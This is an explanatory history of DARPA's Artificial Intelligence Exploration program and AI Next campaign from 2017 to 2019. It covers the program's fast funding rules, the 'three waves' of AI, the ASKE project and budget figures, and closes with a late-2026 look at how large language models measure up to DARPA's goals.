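# How DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Exploration Program Began, 2017–2019

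## Why DARPA wanted a faster way to fund AI research

Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE) is a program through which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds small, risky AI projects. DARPA posts a topic, takes proposals for about a month, and aims to have research teams at work within three months of the posting. Awards can reach $1 million. DARPA announced AIE on July 20, 2018. On September 7, it announced AI Next, a campaign of about $2 billion that combined its new and existing AI programs, and described AIE as a key component. Accounts that date AIE to September are therefore wrong. Peter Highnam, then DARPA's deputy director, gave the correct order in his written statement for the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2019), the record of a hearing on March 12, 2019.

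DARPA took the fast procedure for its Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE) program from Disruptioneering, a scheme that its Defense Sciences Office (DSO) had started a year earlier for research across science and engineering. Much of the case for speed is older than AIE and begins with how DARPA ordinarily spends its money.

### How DARPA ordinarily funds research

DARPA runs no laboratories of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2018), the agency had more than 200 government employees, almost 100 of them program managers, and a budget of roughly $3 billion a year. It spent that money mainly on contracts with companies, universities, nonprofit organizations and federal laboratories. It had six technical offices, including the Defense Sciences Office (DSO), which handled early-stage science, and the Information Innovation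 Office (I2O), which was responsible for much of the computing and AI research.

DARPA's program managers come from universities and industry. They propose the research programs, choose the outside teams and set the milestones for judging progress. Unlike their counterparts at the National Science Foundation, they do not have to consult peer reviewers. They serve for three to five years, and about a quarter of them leave each year. *Innovation at DARPA* (2016), the agency's paper on its own culture, described short tenure as probably DARPA's most distinctive feature and noted that staff badges show the date each holder's term ends.

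This freedom is limited because DARPA's leadership must approve a program before the agency commits millions or tens of millions of dollars to it. The paper quotes Pamela Melroy, then deputy director of another technical office, as saying that a $10 million gamble was one thing, but "if you're spending $80 million, you'd like it to work."

DARPA typically funds an idea for three to five years, long enough to find out whether it is feasible. To recruit teams, it usually publishes a broad agency announcement, a public call for research proposals. DARPA posted a typical one, *Defense Sciences Office Office-wide Broad Agency Announcement* (2017), on June 12, 2017, and kept it open for a year. The office urged researchers to send an executive summary to find out whether it was interested before they wrote an abstract or a full proposal. It did not fix the size or legal form of an award in advance,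 so much remained to be settled after it selected a proposal. A government contracting officer then decided whether the award would be a procurement contract, a grant or some other kind of agreement, and negotiated the terms.

DSO said in August 2017 that its programs often needed six months or longer after a proposal arrived to sign contracts and begin work. At the 2019 hearing, Highnam told the Senate Armed Services Committee that DARPA typically puts out a call, people apply, and the successful applicants are on contract six to nine months later. Both figures are officials' round estimates, given without data on actual awards. They are similar enough to show the size of the problem, since nine months is a quarter of a three-year appointment.

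### The three waves of AI

DARPA aimed AIE at what it calls the third wave of AI, a term from its scheme for dividing the field's history by what machines can do. John Launchbury, a computer scientist who became director of I2O in September 2015, set out the scheme at length in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

In the first wave, which Launchbury calls handcrafted knowledge, experts write down what they know as rules and a computer works out the consequences. His example is the tax preparation program TurboTax, for which tax lawyers and accountants turned the tax code into rules. Such programs reason well about a specific case, but they cannot learn and they handle the physical world poorly. Launchbury illustrates this last problem with DARPA's desert races for driverless cars. No car finished in 2004, partly because the vision systems could not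 distinguish shadows from rocks. Five finished in 2005, after the teams adopted machine learning and probabilistic methods.

Those methods belong to the second wave, statistical learning, which includes face recognition. Engineers build a statistical model, usually a neural network, and train it on data. The network passes the data through layers of calculations that start out random, so it gives wrong answers at first. A training procedure compares each answer with the right one and adjusts the calculations slightly, repeating this 50,000 or 100,000 times until the network can tell one face from another. Launchbury called the results "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable." He showed a picture of a panda that a vision system recognized correctly. After an engineer added a faint, carefully designed distortion that people could not see, the system identified the panda as a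 gibbon with 99 percent certainty.

DARPA used the term "third wave," or contextual adaptation, for AI systems it hoped would build models that explain what they perceive and adapt to new situations with little training. A third-wave system could explain that it labeled a picture a cat because of the ears, paws and fur, whereas a second-wave system could report only that "cat" had the highest probability. Launchbury also described a way to recognize handwriting from one or two examples, using a model of how a hand moves to form each character. He saw early signs that such systems were possible but thought much work remained.

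DARPA was using the three-wave scheme by the spring of 2016, before Launchbury's 2017 account. Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, spoke of the first two waves, and of investments meant to create a third, at the Atlantic Council on May 2, 2016, as reported in Defense One's *Pentagon research chief* (2016). She used an example that Launchbury would later use, a photograph of a small child in which a machine mistook a toothbrush for a baseball bat. Her undated slides from her time as director (Prabhakar, in *Powerful But Limited*) use the same three names for the waves. Launchbury was also presenting the scheme in 2016. That September, a co-founder of the AI company Cogitai wrote in the blog post *three waves of ai* (2016) about hearing "a DARPA synthesis from John Launchbury" at a recent meeting, and added that AI researchers had not quite settled on a name for the third wave. Launchbury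 may well have devised the scheme, but the surviving accounts do not establish whether he or Prabhakar used it first.

### Disruptioneering, 2017

DARPA had tried to shorten its funding process before. In 2015 its Biological Technologies Office launched a simplified call, the "EZ BAA", for efforts of up to $750,000. In *Strategy and Implementation of the Department of Defense's Technology Offsets Initiative*, Prabhakar (2016) told a Senate subcommittee that the call was especially helpful for reaching people unfamiliar with defense procurement. With Disruptioneering, DSO instead wanted to test more ideas sooner, with less money at stake in each.

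The office first set out the rules in an appendix to its June 2017 announcement and introduced the first topics on August 11, in DARPA's *Disruptioneering* (2017). Program managers would develop programs of $5 million or less in total. The time from "idea inception" to contract award was to be under 90 days at first and under 75 days later. Researchers might have as few as 30 days to respond to a topic, and the technical section of a proposal could not exceed eight pages. DSO also supplied standard templates for cost analysis and other requirements, and sample agreements that applicants could read in advance.

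Each project had two phases, a feasibility study and a proof of concept. The appendix set these at six and 12 months, while the August announcement gave ranges of three to six months and 12 to 15 months. DSO capped the first phase at $150,000. Both phases together could cost up to $700,000 under a procurement contract, or $1 million under a grant, a cooperative agreement or an "other transaction", a type of federal agreement generally exempt from procurement law. DSO could fund the first phase alone and decide on the second after seeing the results. A $5 million program could therefore fund five projects at the full $1 million, or a larger number of first-phase studies, of which DSO would continue only a few.

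The first two topics fell outside the three waves of AI. Fundamental Design (FUN DESIGN) sought new mathematical and computational building blocks for designing mechanical systems. Imaging Through Almost Anything, Anywhere (ITA3) explored how sharp a three-dimensional image low-frequency electromagnetic waves could produce, and at what range, through obstacles such as metal containers, walls, soil, fog and water.

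Tyler McQuade, DSO's acting director, said the office was constantly scanning a "vast waterfront" of research and that these "mini-programs" would quickly explore some of the most radical ideas "to see if there's something there to be pursued further." Small, targeted investments would also reduce risk. Kristen Fuller, the office's assistant director for program management, said program managers had only three to five years to pursue their ideas, so DSO wanted to cut the time before research could start. A promising result could then become the basis for a larger program.

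Stefanie Tompkins, DSO's director in 2016, asked in *Innovation at DARPA* why anyone would spend half a year studying whether a project was feasible when starting it would teach them more. Disruptioneering partly met her objection. It began with a six-month feasibility study, but the research team did the study under an award, and its proposal already covered the next twelve months of work.

The 90-day target ran from "idea inception," which a 2025 Disruptioneering announcement defined as the date DARPA posts the notice. If the term meant the same in 2017, the 90 days excluded the time a program manager had spent developing the topic and getting it approved. Researchers had 30 days to submit proposals, which left about 60 for review, negotiation and signature. DSO's old figure of six months or more ran from the arrival of a proposal, so it should be compared with those 60 days. That was still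 a large cut, and DSO sought it mainly by simplifying the paperwork on both sides.

DARPA's *Program Announcement for Disruptioneering (Defense Sciences Office)* (2018) gave the scheme its own standing rules on February 20, 2018, and came with a model other transaction for prototype projects. Congress had first given DARPA the power to use other transactions in 1989. According to the Congressional Research Service, such powers are generally meant to reach commercial developers who are unwilling or unable to work under the government's procurement regulations. When DARPA adopted the same type of agreement for AIE five months after the announcement, it also cited speed. The two sides can negotiate the clauses, federal cost accounting standards do not apply, and an award should take about as long as a commercial contract.

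By then DARPA was calling Disruptioneering successful, but it published no award times or research results with the claim. The scheme still existed in late 2026, when DARPA's *What is a Disruption Opportunity?* promised awards within 120 days of publication, a month longer than the original target.

### The reasons for applying the method to AI

Between July 2018 and July 2019, DARPA and Highnam gave several reasons for extending the method to AI. The first was the speed of the field. DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2018) states, "The pace of discovery in AI science and technology is accelerating worldwide." The February rules for Disruptioneering and the appendix of June 2017 contain nearly the same sentence about "both science and technology". DARPA had adapted to AI an argument it was already using for every field. The claim may have been truer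 of AI than of most sciences in 2018, but DARPA offered no evidence that it was.

The wish to test an idea before paying for a large program has the same origin. Both sets of rules gave DARPA's aim as "determining feasibility and clarifying whether the area is ready for increased investment." Highnam applied this to AI in DARPA's *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018), the public announcement of AIE. He said the intent was to get researchers on contract quickly, and successful projects could lead to larger programs. His slides of October 3, 2018 (Highnam (2018), in *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*) showed a pool of money for short studies alongside the major programs that DARPA would start through broad agency announcements. The studies were to "quantify risks to accelerate new program starts." On this view, a quick study of AI, or of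 another subject such as imaging through walls, also saves time later because a manager who already knows where an idea is likely to fail can make a stronger case for the large program.

Highnam told reporters in 2019 that someone entering a master's program could take part in a proposal and have money and new equipment within three months, inside the life of a one- or two-year degree, according to the column *DARPA’s ‘AI Next’ Program Bearing Fruit*. Under the ordinary process, a nine-month wait would use up most of a one-year degree. This argument applies to any university research. AIE fits students' schedules less well than he suggested, because three months of waiting and 18 months of research add up to 21 months, which is too long for a one-year degree. He made the remark a year after the launch, so it may describe an advantage that DARPA noticed later. However, he had already brought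 up AIE at the Senate hearing in reply to a point about the AI workforce, saying that DARPA "really had to get more people engaged."

DARPA cited competition with other countries as a reason for speed in AI in particular. In the July 2018 announcement, it said that it aimed to "outpace competing, global AI science and technology discovery efforts", a phrase with no equivalent in the announcements for Disruptioneering. DARPA named no rival there, but Senator Joni Ernst, who chaired the 2019 hearing, cited China's plan to lead in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in the field would rule the world. In his written statement, Highnam connected the rivalry with the choice of subject, saying that research around the world concentrated largely on the second wave, whereas DARPA was also working toward the third. Competition is a reason for haste in any contested technology, however,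 and Ernst listed hypersonic weapons and quantum computing alongside AI.

The last reason, and the one most closely tied to AI, was uncertainty about the third wave itself. "We don't know what the third wave is going to look like yet," Highnam told the reporters in 2019, and he presented the AIE awards as the response. In the program announcement a year earlier, DARPA had similarly proposed to explore what third-wave technologies "could be". A large program needs milestones written in advance, and these are hard to write for a kind of system that nobody can yet describe. Several small projects can pursue different guesses at once.

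Despite the uncertainty, DARPA was already running large programs on third-wave AI by the time of the hearing. Explainable AI sought machine-learning systems that could give reasons for their decisions. Lifelong Learning Machines, announced in 2017, sought systems that keep learning in use without forgetting what they knew. Each program addressed a part of the third wave that was definite enough to build a program around. DARPA meant AIE for ideas that were not yet that definite, and it wrote this purpose into its rules, which allowed it to set aside a proposal that would give no insight into the possible technical elements of third-wave AI.

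## The July 2018 announcement and the first call for proposals

DARPA announced AIE on July 20, 2018, and published the program's standing rules, program announcement DARPA-PA-18-02, the same day. The rules were in effect for one year and provided no funding by themselves. Researchers could apply only after DARPA posted an AIE Opportunity, a call for proposals on a single topic. DARPA posted the first, Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction (ASKE), on August 17.

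### From topic to payment

DARPA committed to posting each AIE Opportunity on FedBizOpps, then the federal website for contract notices, and keeping it open for at least 30 days. Applicants had to submit a technical plan, a price and a set of administrative forms, using DARPA's template for each. DARPA also published a model agreement, which applicants had to read before applying. They could return a copy with suggested changes. If they did not, DARPA assumed that they accepted the terms. DARPA therefore learned of disagreements when a proposal arrived instead of weeks later, in negotiation.

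Almost anyone could apply, including foreign organizations that complied with US security and export rules. Government laboratories had to show that the private sector could not do the work. DARPA warned that some steps, such as registering for a business or taxpayer identification number, could take up to a month, so the short application window was probably hardest for newcomers.

Reviewers applied three criteria, in descending order of importance: scientific and technical merit, potential contribution to DARPA's mission, and price. They did not compare proposals with one another. To qualify for funding, a proposal had to have strengths that outweighed its weaknesses, and it could not have so many weaknesses that fixing them would require extensive negotiation or a new submission. DARPA warned that it might not have enough money to fund every proposal that qualified.

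As in Disruptioneering, each project had two phases, a feasibility study and a proof of concept, and DARPA could fund the first before deciding on the second. The study was to take about three to nine months and the proof of concept about nine to 15. DARPA did not expect the two phases together to exceed 18 months, so a project could not take the maximum time for both.

The $1 million cap covered both phases and included any share of the cost that the research team paid itself. A team that had to contribute a third could receive at most about $667,000 from DARPA. DARPA made a fixed payment each time a team completed a milestone agreed in advance. This reduced paperwork, but a team that overspent could not expect DARPA to cover the difference.

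The team generally kept ownership of the data and software it produced, while the government received a license to use them. DARPA planned no purchases at the end of the second phase, but it could extend the agreement to develop a promising prototype further. The law also allowed a production contract to follow a successful project.

### Why DARPA used other transactions

Every AIE award was an "other transaction" for a prototype project. Such agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchasing, so DARPA did not have to follow the regulation's 45-day response period, which would have taken up half of the 90 days. A 30-day window gave DARPA 15 more days for review and negotiation.

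Congress had attached conditions to this freedom. DARPA could use an other transaction for a prototype only if the project met one of the following:

- At least one "nontraditional" defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part to a significant extent.
- All the significant participants outside the federal government are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
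- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

A nontraditional contractor is one that has gone at least a year without doing Defense Department work subject to the full federal cost accounting standards. Many technology companies would qualify. Nonprofit universities count as research institutions, so they did not have to share costs either. The conditions mainly affected established defense contractors, which could either bring in a university or a nontraditional contractor for an essential part of the work or find a third of the money elsewhere.

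The authority did not suit exploratory research well. It covers prototype projects "directly relevant to enhancing the mission effectiveness of military personnel" or to improving their equipment, whereas DARPA wanted to find out what third-wave AI might be. DARPA therefore read "prototype" broadly to include proofs of concept and demonstrations of technical usefulness, and gave the ultimate goal of each call as research that leads to a prototype.

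ASKE fits that reading fairly well, since its teams had to describe a prototype system after three months and release code after five. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Mitigations of Emergent Execution (AIMEE)*, a call from October 2019, fits it only loosely. It sought basic research on how attackers can make a computer perform operations its designers never intended, and on whether AI could predict such weaknesses from a design. Teams had to produce a theory, case studies and the outline of a general method, and the last milestone was a report, but they would still have signed a prototype agreement. DARPA seems to have chosen the agreement more for its speed and flexibility than because it suited the research.

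### Permission to publish

Academic researchers would also have wanted to know whether they could publish their results. Federal policy places as few restrictions as possible on "fundamental research", meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. In July 2018, DARPA said AIE might fund both fundamental and other research, and that it expected to require some teams to get its permission before publishing anything. Eight months and six calls later, Highnam told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the work was "all unclassified, all fundamental".

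The two statements are compatible, because the first was a forecast for a year of calls and the second described the calls so far. The forecast may also have been standard wording, since nearly the same sentence appears in DARPA's *Program Announcement for Disruptioneering* (2025), which covers research of every kind. The ASKE call supports Highnam's remark, because it required teams to release their results under open-source licenses unless DARPA specified otherwise. But it is only one of the six calls, and the remark was a brief aside in his opening statement.

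### What the 90 days measured

DARPA described the 90-day promise in several ways. In the standing rules, it promised awards "within 90 days" without saying when the 90 days began. Elsewhere in the same rules, it described going "from idea inception to exploration" in fewer than 90 days and making a new investment less than 90 days from "AIE Opportunity inception". In the public announcement issued that day, DARPA counted three months from the announcement of an opportunity to the start of work.

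Highnam's written statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee mixed two starting points, the proposal and the announcement, by describing projects that moved "from proposal to project kick-off within 3 months of an opportunity announcement". In his spoken testimony, he said more clearly that DARPA awarded contracts within 90 days of posting the topic.

The promise would be much stricter if the count began with the program manager's first idea instead of the posting. If the count began only when proposals arrived, a team answering a 30-day call could wait 120 days from the posting.

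The period most likely began on the posting date. Highnam used that date in his own summary of the program, and DARPA adopted it explicitly when it renewed the rules in August 2019. It also matches the definition of "idea inception" in the 2025 Disruptioneering rules. The end of the period remained less clear, because the signing of an award and the start of work can be days or weeks apart.

### The first call: ASKE

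ASKE concerned the computer models that scientists use to study complex systems, such as an epidemic or a growing crop. Joshua Elliott, a program manager in the Information Innovation Office (I2O), ran the project. DARPA's *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction (ASKE)* explained that such models take much manual work to build and often contain their makers' biases. Few scientists are also expert software engineers, so the code tends to be error-prone and hard to check or update. A model of plant growth, for example, may need new equations once researchers discover that ground-level ozone damages plants.

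DARPA divided the problem into two technical areas and required each proposal to address only one. In the first, machine-assisted curation, teams would develop software to read a model's code, its documentation and the scientific literature. The software would represent the model's meaning in a form a computer can work with, add newly discovered causes and effects, and turn the revised model back into working code.

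The second area, machine-assisted inference, involved using models to answer questions. An expert might ask how an epidemic will develop, how it would respond to a new measure, or what would have happened under a different policy. The software would translate the question into runs of a model, look for flaws in the output and explain the results in readable form. DARPA also wanted it to generate and test its own hypotheses. Both areas called for explanations, which connected ASKE with the third wave.

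Proposals were due on September 17, 31 days after the posting. DARPA told applicants to plan for a start on November 1, two weeks before the 90-day mark of November 15. That left 45 days for review, negotiation and signature. On August 30, 18 days before the deadline, DARPA amended the standing rules on review and selection and part of the template for the technical plan.

The first phase lasted six months and could cost up to $300,000, twice the limit that Disruptioneering had set for a first phase in 2017. The second lasted 12 months and could cost up to $700,000. Each team's final report on the first phase was due in month five and had to include the measured accuracy of its method and a comparison with the best alternatives, so DARPA would have evidence when it decided which projects to continue.

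DARPA's *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Development of Scientific Models* (2021) says the agency brought researchers "on board within three months" of the call. It gives no award dates, and "on board" could mean selected, under contract or already at work. Highnam said in 2019 that DARPA had by then done this six times, also without giving dates. The planned start of November 1 makes the claim about ASKE plausible but does not establish when anyone signed an agreement.

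According to Elliott, extending an existing epidemiology model with additional dimensions and states was 50 times as fast with the tools as with the best manual methods, and creating a new model in a different field was eight times as fast as with current procedures. DARPA did not describe how it timed the manual work or how many trials it ran, and neither figure measures whether the resulting models were more accurate. The figures are best read as results from two demonstrations rather than as a general rate of improvement.

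The COVID-19 pandemic provided a more practical test. ASKE was scheduled to end around the end of April 2020, when researchers were producing hundreds of models of the virus and its spread. The software company Galois used its ASKE tools to adapt national models to local conditions, so planners could judge which best predicted the need for intensive-care beds and ventilators. Researchers at Harvard Medical School used ASKE tools to list candidate drugs for laboratory experiments. DARPA reported positive early results for vitamin D and a compound called MDL-28170, but these results are much weaker evidence than a successful trial in patients.

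ASKE also led to a larger program, as Highnam had hoped AIE projects would. DARPA intended Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling (ASKEM) to turn the separate tools into a lasting system for building, combining and updating models in several fields, beginning with epidemics and space weather. DARPA returned to its usual broad agency announcement for ASKEM and was no longer limited to other transactions.

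DARPA scheduled an information day for ASKEM applicants on December 8, 2021, more than three years after it had posted the ASKE call and about 19 months after ASKE's planned end. The fast procedure shortened the wait for the first study but did not remove the wait for a large program. ASKE is a favorable example, because DARPA chose to publicize it when the agency had launched nearly 30 AIE topics. DARPA said an AIE project can also be useful by showing where a field needs to advance before the agency commits to something larger.

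### Later versions of the rules

The first set of rules expired on July 20, 2019, and DARPA replaced it on August 1 with a version that ran for another year. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches AI exploration funding opp* reproduced the new version's main passages. DARPA now said it intended to make awards within 90 days of posting a call, although it left the older phrase about "idea inception" in the introduction. It also removed "third wave" from the summary of what it wanted to fund but kept the term in the introduction.

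Calls under the new version set a specific deadline for signing awards. In 2018, DARPA had said only that it could drop a proposal if the two sides failed to agree within a reasonable time. It posted the AIMEE call on October 9, 2019, with proposals due on November 8, and reserved the right to end negotiations over any award that both sides had not signed by January 6, 2020, 89 days after the posting. If DARPA enforced such a deadline, every award it made would meet the 90-day target, because it would drop any that ran late. The risk fell on applicants, who could be selected and still lose the funding if negotiations took too long.

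DARPA continued to renew AIE. *DARPA Releases Program Announcement for AI Exploration Initiative* (Cooper, 2023) reported on a version that still sought third-wave AI and gave applicants 30 days. DARPA later extended that version to October 29, 2024. It opened the next one, DARPA-PA-25-03, on December 5, 2024, and closed it on December 4, 2025.

The summary of DARPA-PA-25-03 published by OrangeSlices AI, a federal contracting website, does not mention the third wave. The 2019 summary had already used the same wording, so the omission was not a new direction. DARPA kept its goal of making an award within 90 days of posting and its right to stop negotiating when the time ran out.

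No known successor to DARPA-PA-25-03 appeared in 2026. But DARPA has used Disruptioneering for at least one AI topic. FedOps, another contracting website, lists a call on high-assurance AI systems with a limit of $2 million per award, twice the 2018 AIE limit.

Disruptioneering now has a limit of 120 days, a month longer than AIE's, and most of the extra time goes to applicants. DARPA published one Disruptioneering call on October 14, 2026, with proposals due December 14, which leaves 59 days for review and signature. An AIE call that gave applicants 30 days left 60 days for those steps.

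## The AI Next campaign of September 2018

Steven Walker, DARPA's director, announced AI Next on September 7, 2018, in his closing remarks at a three-day symposium for the agency's 60th anniversary in National Harbor, Maryland. AIE had begun seven weeks earlier, and researchers still had ten days to submit proposals for its first call, ASKE. Walker made AIE part of the new campaign, which covered all of DARPA's AI investments.

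### Aims and technical areas

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence* reported three strategic aims from the speech. DARPA would focus its AI research on contextual reasoning, the ability it associated with the third wave. It would apply current and emerging AI to pressing security problems. It would also study how existing AI works internally, partly so that engineers could guarantee the performance of military and safety-critical systems.

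AI Next was therefore less of a third-wave campaign than its publicity suggested, because two of its three aims largely concerned existing machine learning. Highnam was open about this, telling reporters in July 2019 that "we haven't completed the second wave of technologies," according to DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare* (2019).

DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* divides the work into five technical areas:

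- New capabilities covered practical uses of AI in the Defense Department. One goal was to cut the time needed to approve a software system for military use to a single day.
- Robust AI dealt with failures that engineers did not yet understand well. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), a budget document for applied computing research, describes a program that fits this area. Assured Autonomy was developing ways to check continually that a machine that learns stays within safe limits, including monitors that detect when its surroundings no longer resemble its training data.
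- Adversarial AI dealt with deliberate deception, such as the altered panda picture in Launchbury's talk. The equivalent document for basic research, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), includes a program to measure how easily false data misleads machine-learning systems and to build defenses.
- High-performance AI sought more computation from less electricity and less labeled data. DARPA said it had already run AI algorithms on analog hardware 1,000 times as fast as on the best digital processors, with 1,000 times the power efficiency.
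- Next-generation AI covered explanation and common sense. Machine Common Sense, a program that DARPA launched in October 2018, had one group of researchers model what young children learn about objects, places and people. Another would build a store of everyday knowledge by reading the web.

### The place of AIE in the campaign

DARPA (2018) said that more than 20 of its programs were advancing the state of the art in AI and that more than 60 others were applying AI in some way. Walker put the total at 80 of the agency's 250 programs. DARPA planned to add more over the next 12 months through several broad agency announcements, its ordinary process for large programs.

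AIE had a narrower role, which Walker tied to only one of the campaign's three aims when he called it "a quick-turn, research-funding mechanism" for "deep dives" into a potential third wave. Its share of the money was probably small, since even 100 awards at the $1 million maximum would have used only 5 percent of the $2 billion. When DARPA called AIE a "key component", it described the program's purpose more than its size.

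DARPA had used similar language before it announced the campaign. In the AIE rules of July 20, DARPA called the program "one key element" of a broader AI investment strategy. Officials may already have been planning AI Next, or they may have meant the programs DARPA was running at the time.

### Who led the work

Walker had been director since November 2017, after about four years as deputy director. At the end of his speech, he credited his deputy, Highnam, with leading the AI Next effort. Highnam had also spoken for AIE in July, and he later explained both efforts to Congress and the press. He is the official most closely linked to the two announcements, but that does not establish that he designed AIE.

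The method came from DSO, but DARPA described AIE as an agency-wide program. The AIE rules list no technical office as the program's owner, and the only contact they list is D. Peter Donaghue, an agreements officer whose job was to negotiate awards. Valerie Browning, DSO's director, later spoke publicly about both AI Next and AIE, as ExecutiveGov's *DARPA's Valerie Browning* reported.

I2O handled much of DARPA's AI research, and Launchbury had popularized the three waves while he was its director, so it might seem the more likely origin of AIE. Brian Pierce was I2O's director by March 2018, according to NDIA's *Brian Pierce, Ph.D*. His biography at ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory, credits him with helping to develop and carry out I2O's strategy for AI, data analytics and cyber research between 2014 and 2019, but does not mention AIE.

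John Everett, Pierce's deputy, helped explain the program publicly. A Defense One (2018) article on AIE quoted his warning that impressive advances "tend to overstate the capabilities of the system". He also wrote an essay on DARPA and AI whose opening is nearly identical to that of Highnam's 2019 statement to the Senate (Everett, in *A Protean Technology*). The two men clearly drew on the same material, but it is unclear which text came first.

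Joshua Elliott, who managed ASKE, also worked at I2O from 2017 to 2023, according to Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. I2O therefore helped explain AIE and carry it out, but no known source shows that it designed the program. DARPA has since renamed I2O the Information Processing Techniques Office.

### How much of the $2 billion was new

In its written announcement, DARPA promised "more than $2 billion" for the campaign over several years, but its director, Walker, spoke the same day of a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan". The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization, reported "up to $2 billion". By November, DARPA (2018) was writing "upwards of $2 billion". According to MeriTalk, Highnam later gave a figure of "about $400 million a year", which comes to $2 billion over five years.

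All these figures include existing programs, so none of them shows how much DARPA was adding. Chris Cornillie, a market analyst at Bloomberg Government, compared the total with what the agency already planned to spend. DARPA expected to invest $448 million in AI research in fiscal 2019, up from $307 million in fiscal 2017. Five years at the 2019 level would cost $2.24 billion, so DARPA could have cut its annual AI spending by about a tenth and still spent $2 billion.

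Cornillie, in *Can Pentagon Bridge Artificial Intelligence's 'Valley of Death'?*, concluded that AI Next "more or less reflects continuity" and that the amount of new spending was unclear. Highnam (2019) similarly told senators, in *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, that AI Next was "simply a continuing part of its historic investment" in the field. Six months before the launch, Walker had told reporters that DARPA was "investing pretty heavily" in third-wave AI, according to Roll Call's *DARPA Chief Touts Artificial Intelligence Efforts* (2018).

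The comparison with $448 million depends on what counts as AI. Cornillie attributed the figure to the Pentagon's budget request but did not explain how he had selected the programs. In March 2019, he searched the fiscal 2020 request for five terms, including "machine learning" and "neural network", and found $506 million in AI-related work at DARPA (Cornillie, *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*). Inside Defense, citing the Defense Department, reported $409 million for fiscal 2020, about a fifth less. If the $448 million figure for 2019 was too high by the same proportion, DARPA was planning to spend about $362 million that year, and $400 million a year would have been a modest increase.

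DARPA's budget documents are firmer evidence, because they show what the agency planned for the same years before and after the announcement. One project in its applied research budget covers language technology, explainable AI and cooperation between people and machines. In February 2018, it was called Language Understanding and Symbiotic Automation. By March 2019, DARPA had renamed it Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis and sharply raised its planned funding. The earlier funding plan is in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018).

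| Fiscal year | Planned in February 2018 | Planned in March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $90.8 million | $161.2 million |
| 2021 | $81.9 million | $166.9 million |
| 2022 | $89.9 million | $170.3 million |
| 2023 | $89.9 million | $181.9 million |

Over the four years, the plan grew from about $353 million to $680 million. DARPA attributed the increase for 2020 to new AI programs and requested about $64 million that year for three of them. One, Accelerating Artificial Intelligence, would work on judging people's trustworthiness, approving military software and restoring movement to patients with damage to the central nervous system. These aims closely match goals in Highnam's October 2018 slides, which covered AI Next. The slides' goals were a security clearance in a week, software approval in a day and a way to bridge a break in the spinal cord. At least part of the increase therefore probably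 belonged to the campaign.

Some of the money may have come from other computing research. DARPA cut its four-year plan for a neighboring project on computer hardware by about $95 million, while the budget line containing both that project and the AI project grew by about $251 million. In basic research, DARPA raised its plan for 2020 by $18 million and attributed the rise to an "expansion of Artificial Intelligence initiatives". The 2020 increases for the AI project and basic research total about $89 million, more than a fifth of the $409 million DARPA requested for AI that year.

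These figures are plans and requests, not records of spending. The growth had begun before AI Next. In February 2018, DARPA cited new AI programs as the reason for an increase in 2019. Congress then added $40 million for AI to the agency's applied and basic research budgets for that year. The White House later put DARPA's AI research at $459 million for fiscal 2021, $50 million more than in 2020. Cornillie was right that the $2 billion mostly continued existing work, but the campaign also came with a substantial increase.

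A public commitment over several years could matter even where the money was not new, because a university laboratory hiring doctoral students or a company building a research team needs some confidence that a sponsor will still be interested in the subject in three or four years. Browning said the funding allowed DARPA to introduce programs "at an appropriate rate for the community to respond". DARPA also held a colloquium in Alexandria, Virginia, in March 2019 to make its AI research better known. However, the $2 billion was a statement of intent, since Congress votes on the agency's budget every year.

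### The premise in late 2026

DARPA based the campaign on what it saw as the weaknesses of second-wave machine learning systems. In the September announcement, it said these systems needed large amounts of high-quality training data, did not adapt to changing conditions, offered limited guarantees of performance and could not explain their results. Walker added that "their training must cover every eventuality", which he called ultimately impossible.

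That was a reasonable description of most AI in 2018. Defense One gave the example of an algorithm that could identify a dog's breed but could not determine whether the dog needed food and water. The National Press Foundation's *An Inside Look at the Agency Funding the Pentagon’s Next-Generation Technology*, an account of a briefing by DARPA officials, gives the example of a request to "pick up the living room", which a person would understand but a computer at the time would not.

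The large language models of late 2026, which are products of statistical learning, handle both examples easily. Developers train a neural network on an enormous collection of text, usually with images and computer code, and then on feedback about its answers. The resulting model can often do a task that nobody specifically trained it for, working from a written instruction or a few examples. It uses the rest of a conversation to interpret an ambiguous request. Training did not have to cover every eventuality, because much of what a model learns from one kind of material carries over to another.

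DARPA's other objections have held up better. Large models still need vast amounts of data for their initial training, although users no longer need thousands of labeled examples for each new task. A model can adapt to the information it is given, but its network ordinarily doesn't change while people use it. It needs stored notes or further training to retain what it learns, which falls short of the continual learning DARPA sought in its Lifelong Learning Machines program.

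Reliability remains a harder problem. A model can solve a difficult problem and then make a basic mistake on an easier one, or produce a false statement with no sign of uncertainty. Developers can measure how often these errors occur on a set of tests, but they cannot guarantee what a model will do in every situation outside those tests. A low average error rate gives a military commander less assurance than the performance guarantee Walker wanted.

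Walker described the goal of explainable AI as a machine that says "here's the answer, and here's why I think this is the right answer". Current models give such explanations fluently, but the explanations are themselves generated text and may not describe the process that produced the answer. Researchers can trace some of the calculations inside a large network but cannot yet fully explain them. A persuasive but inaccurate explanation could lead an operator to trust a wrong answer.

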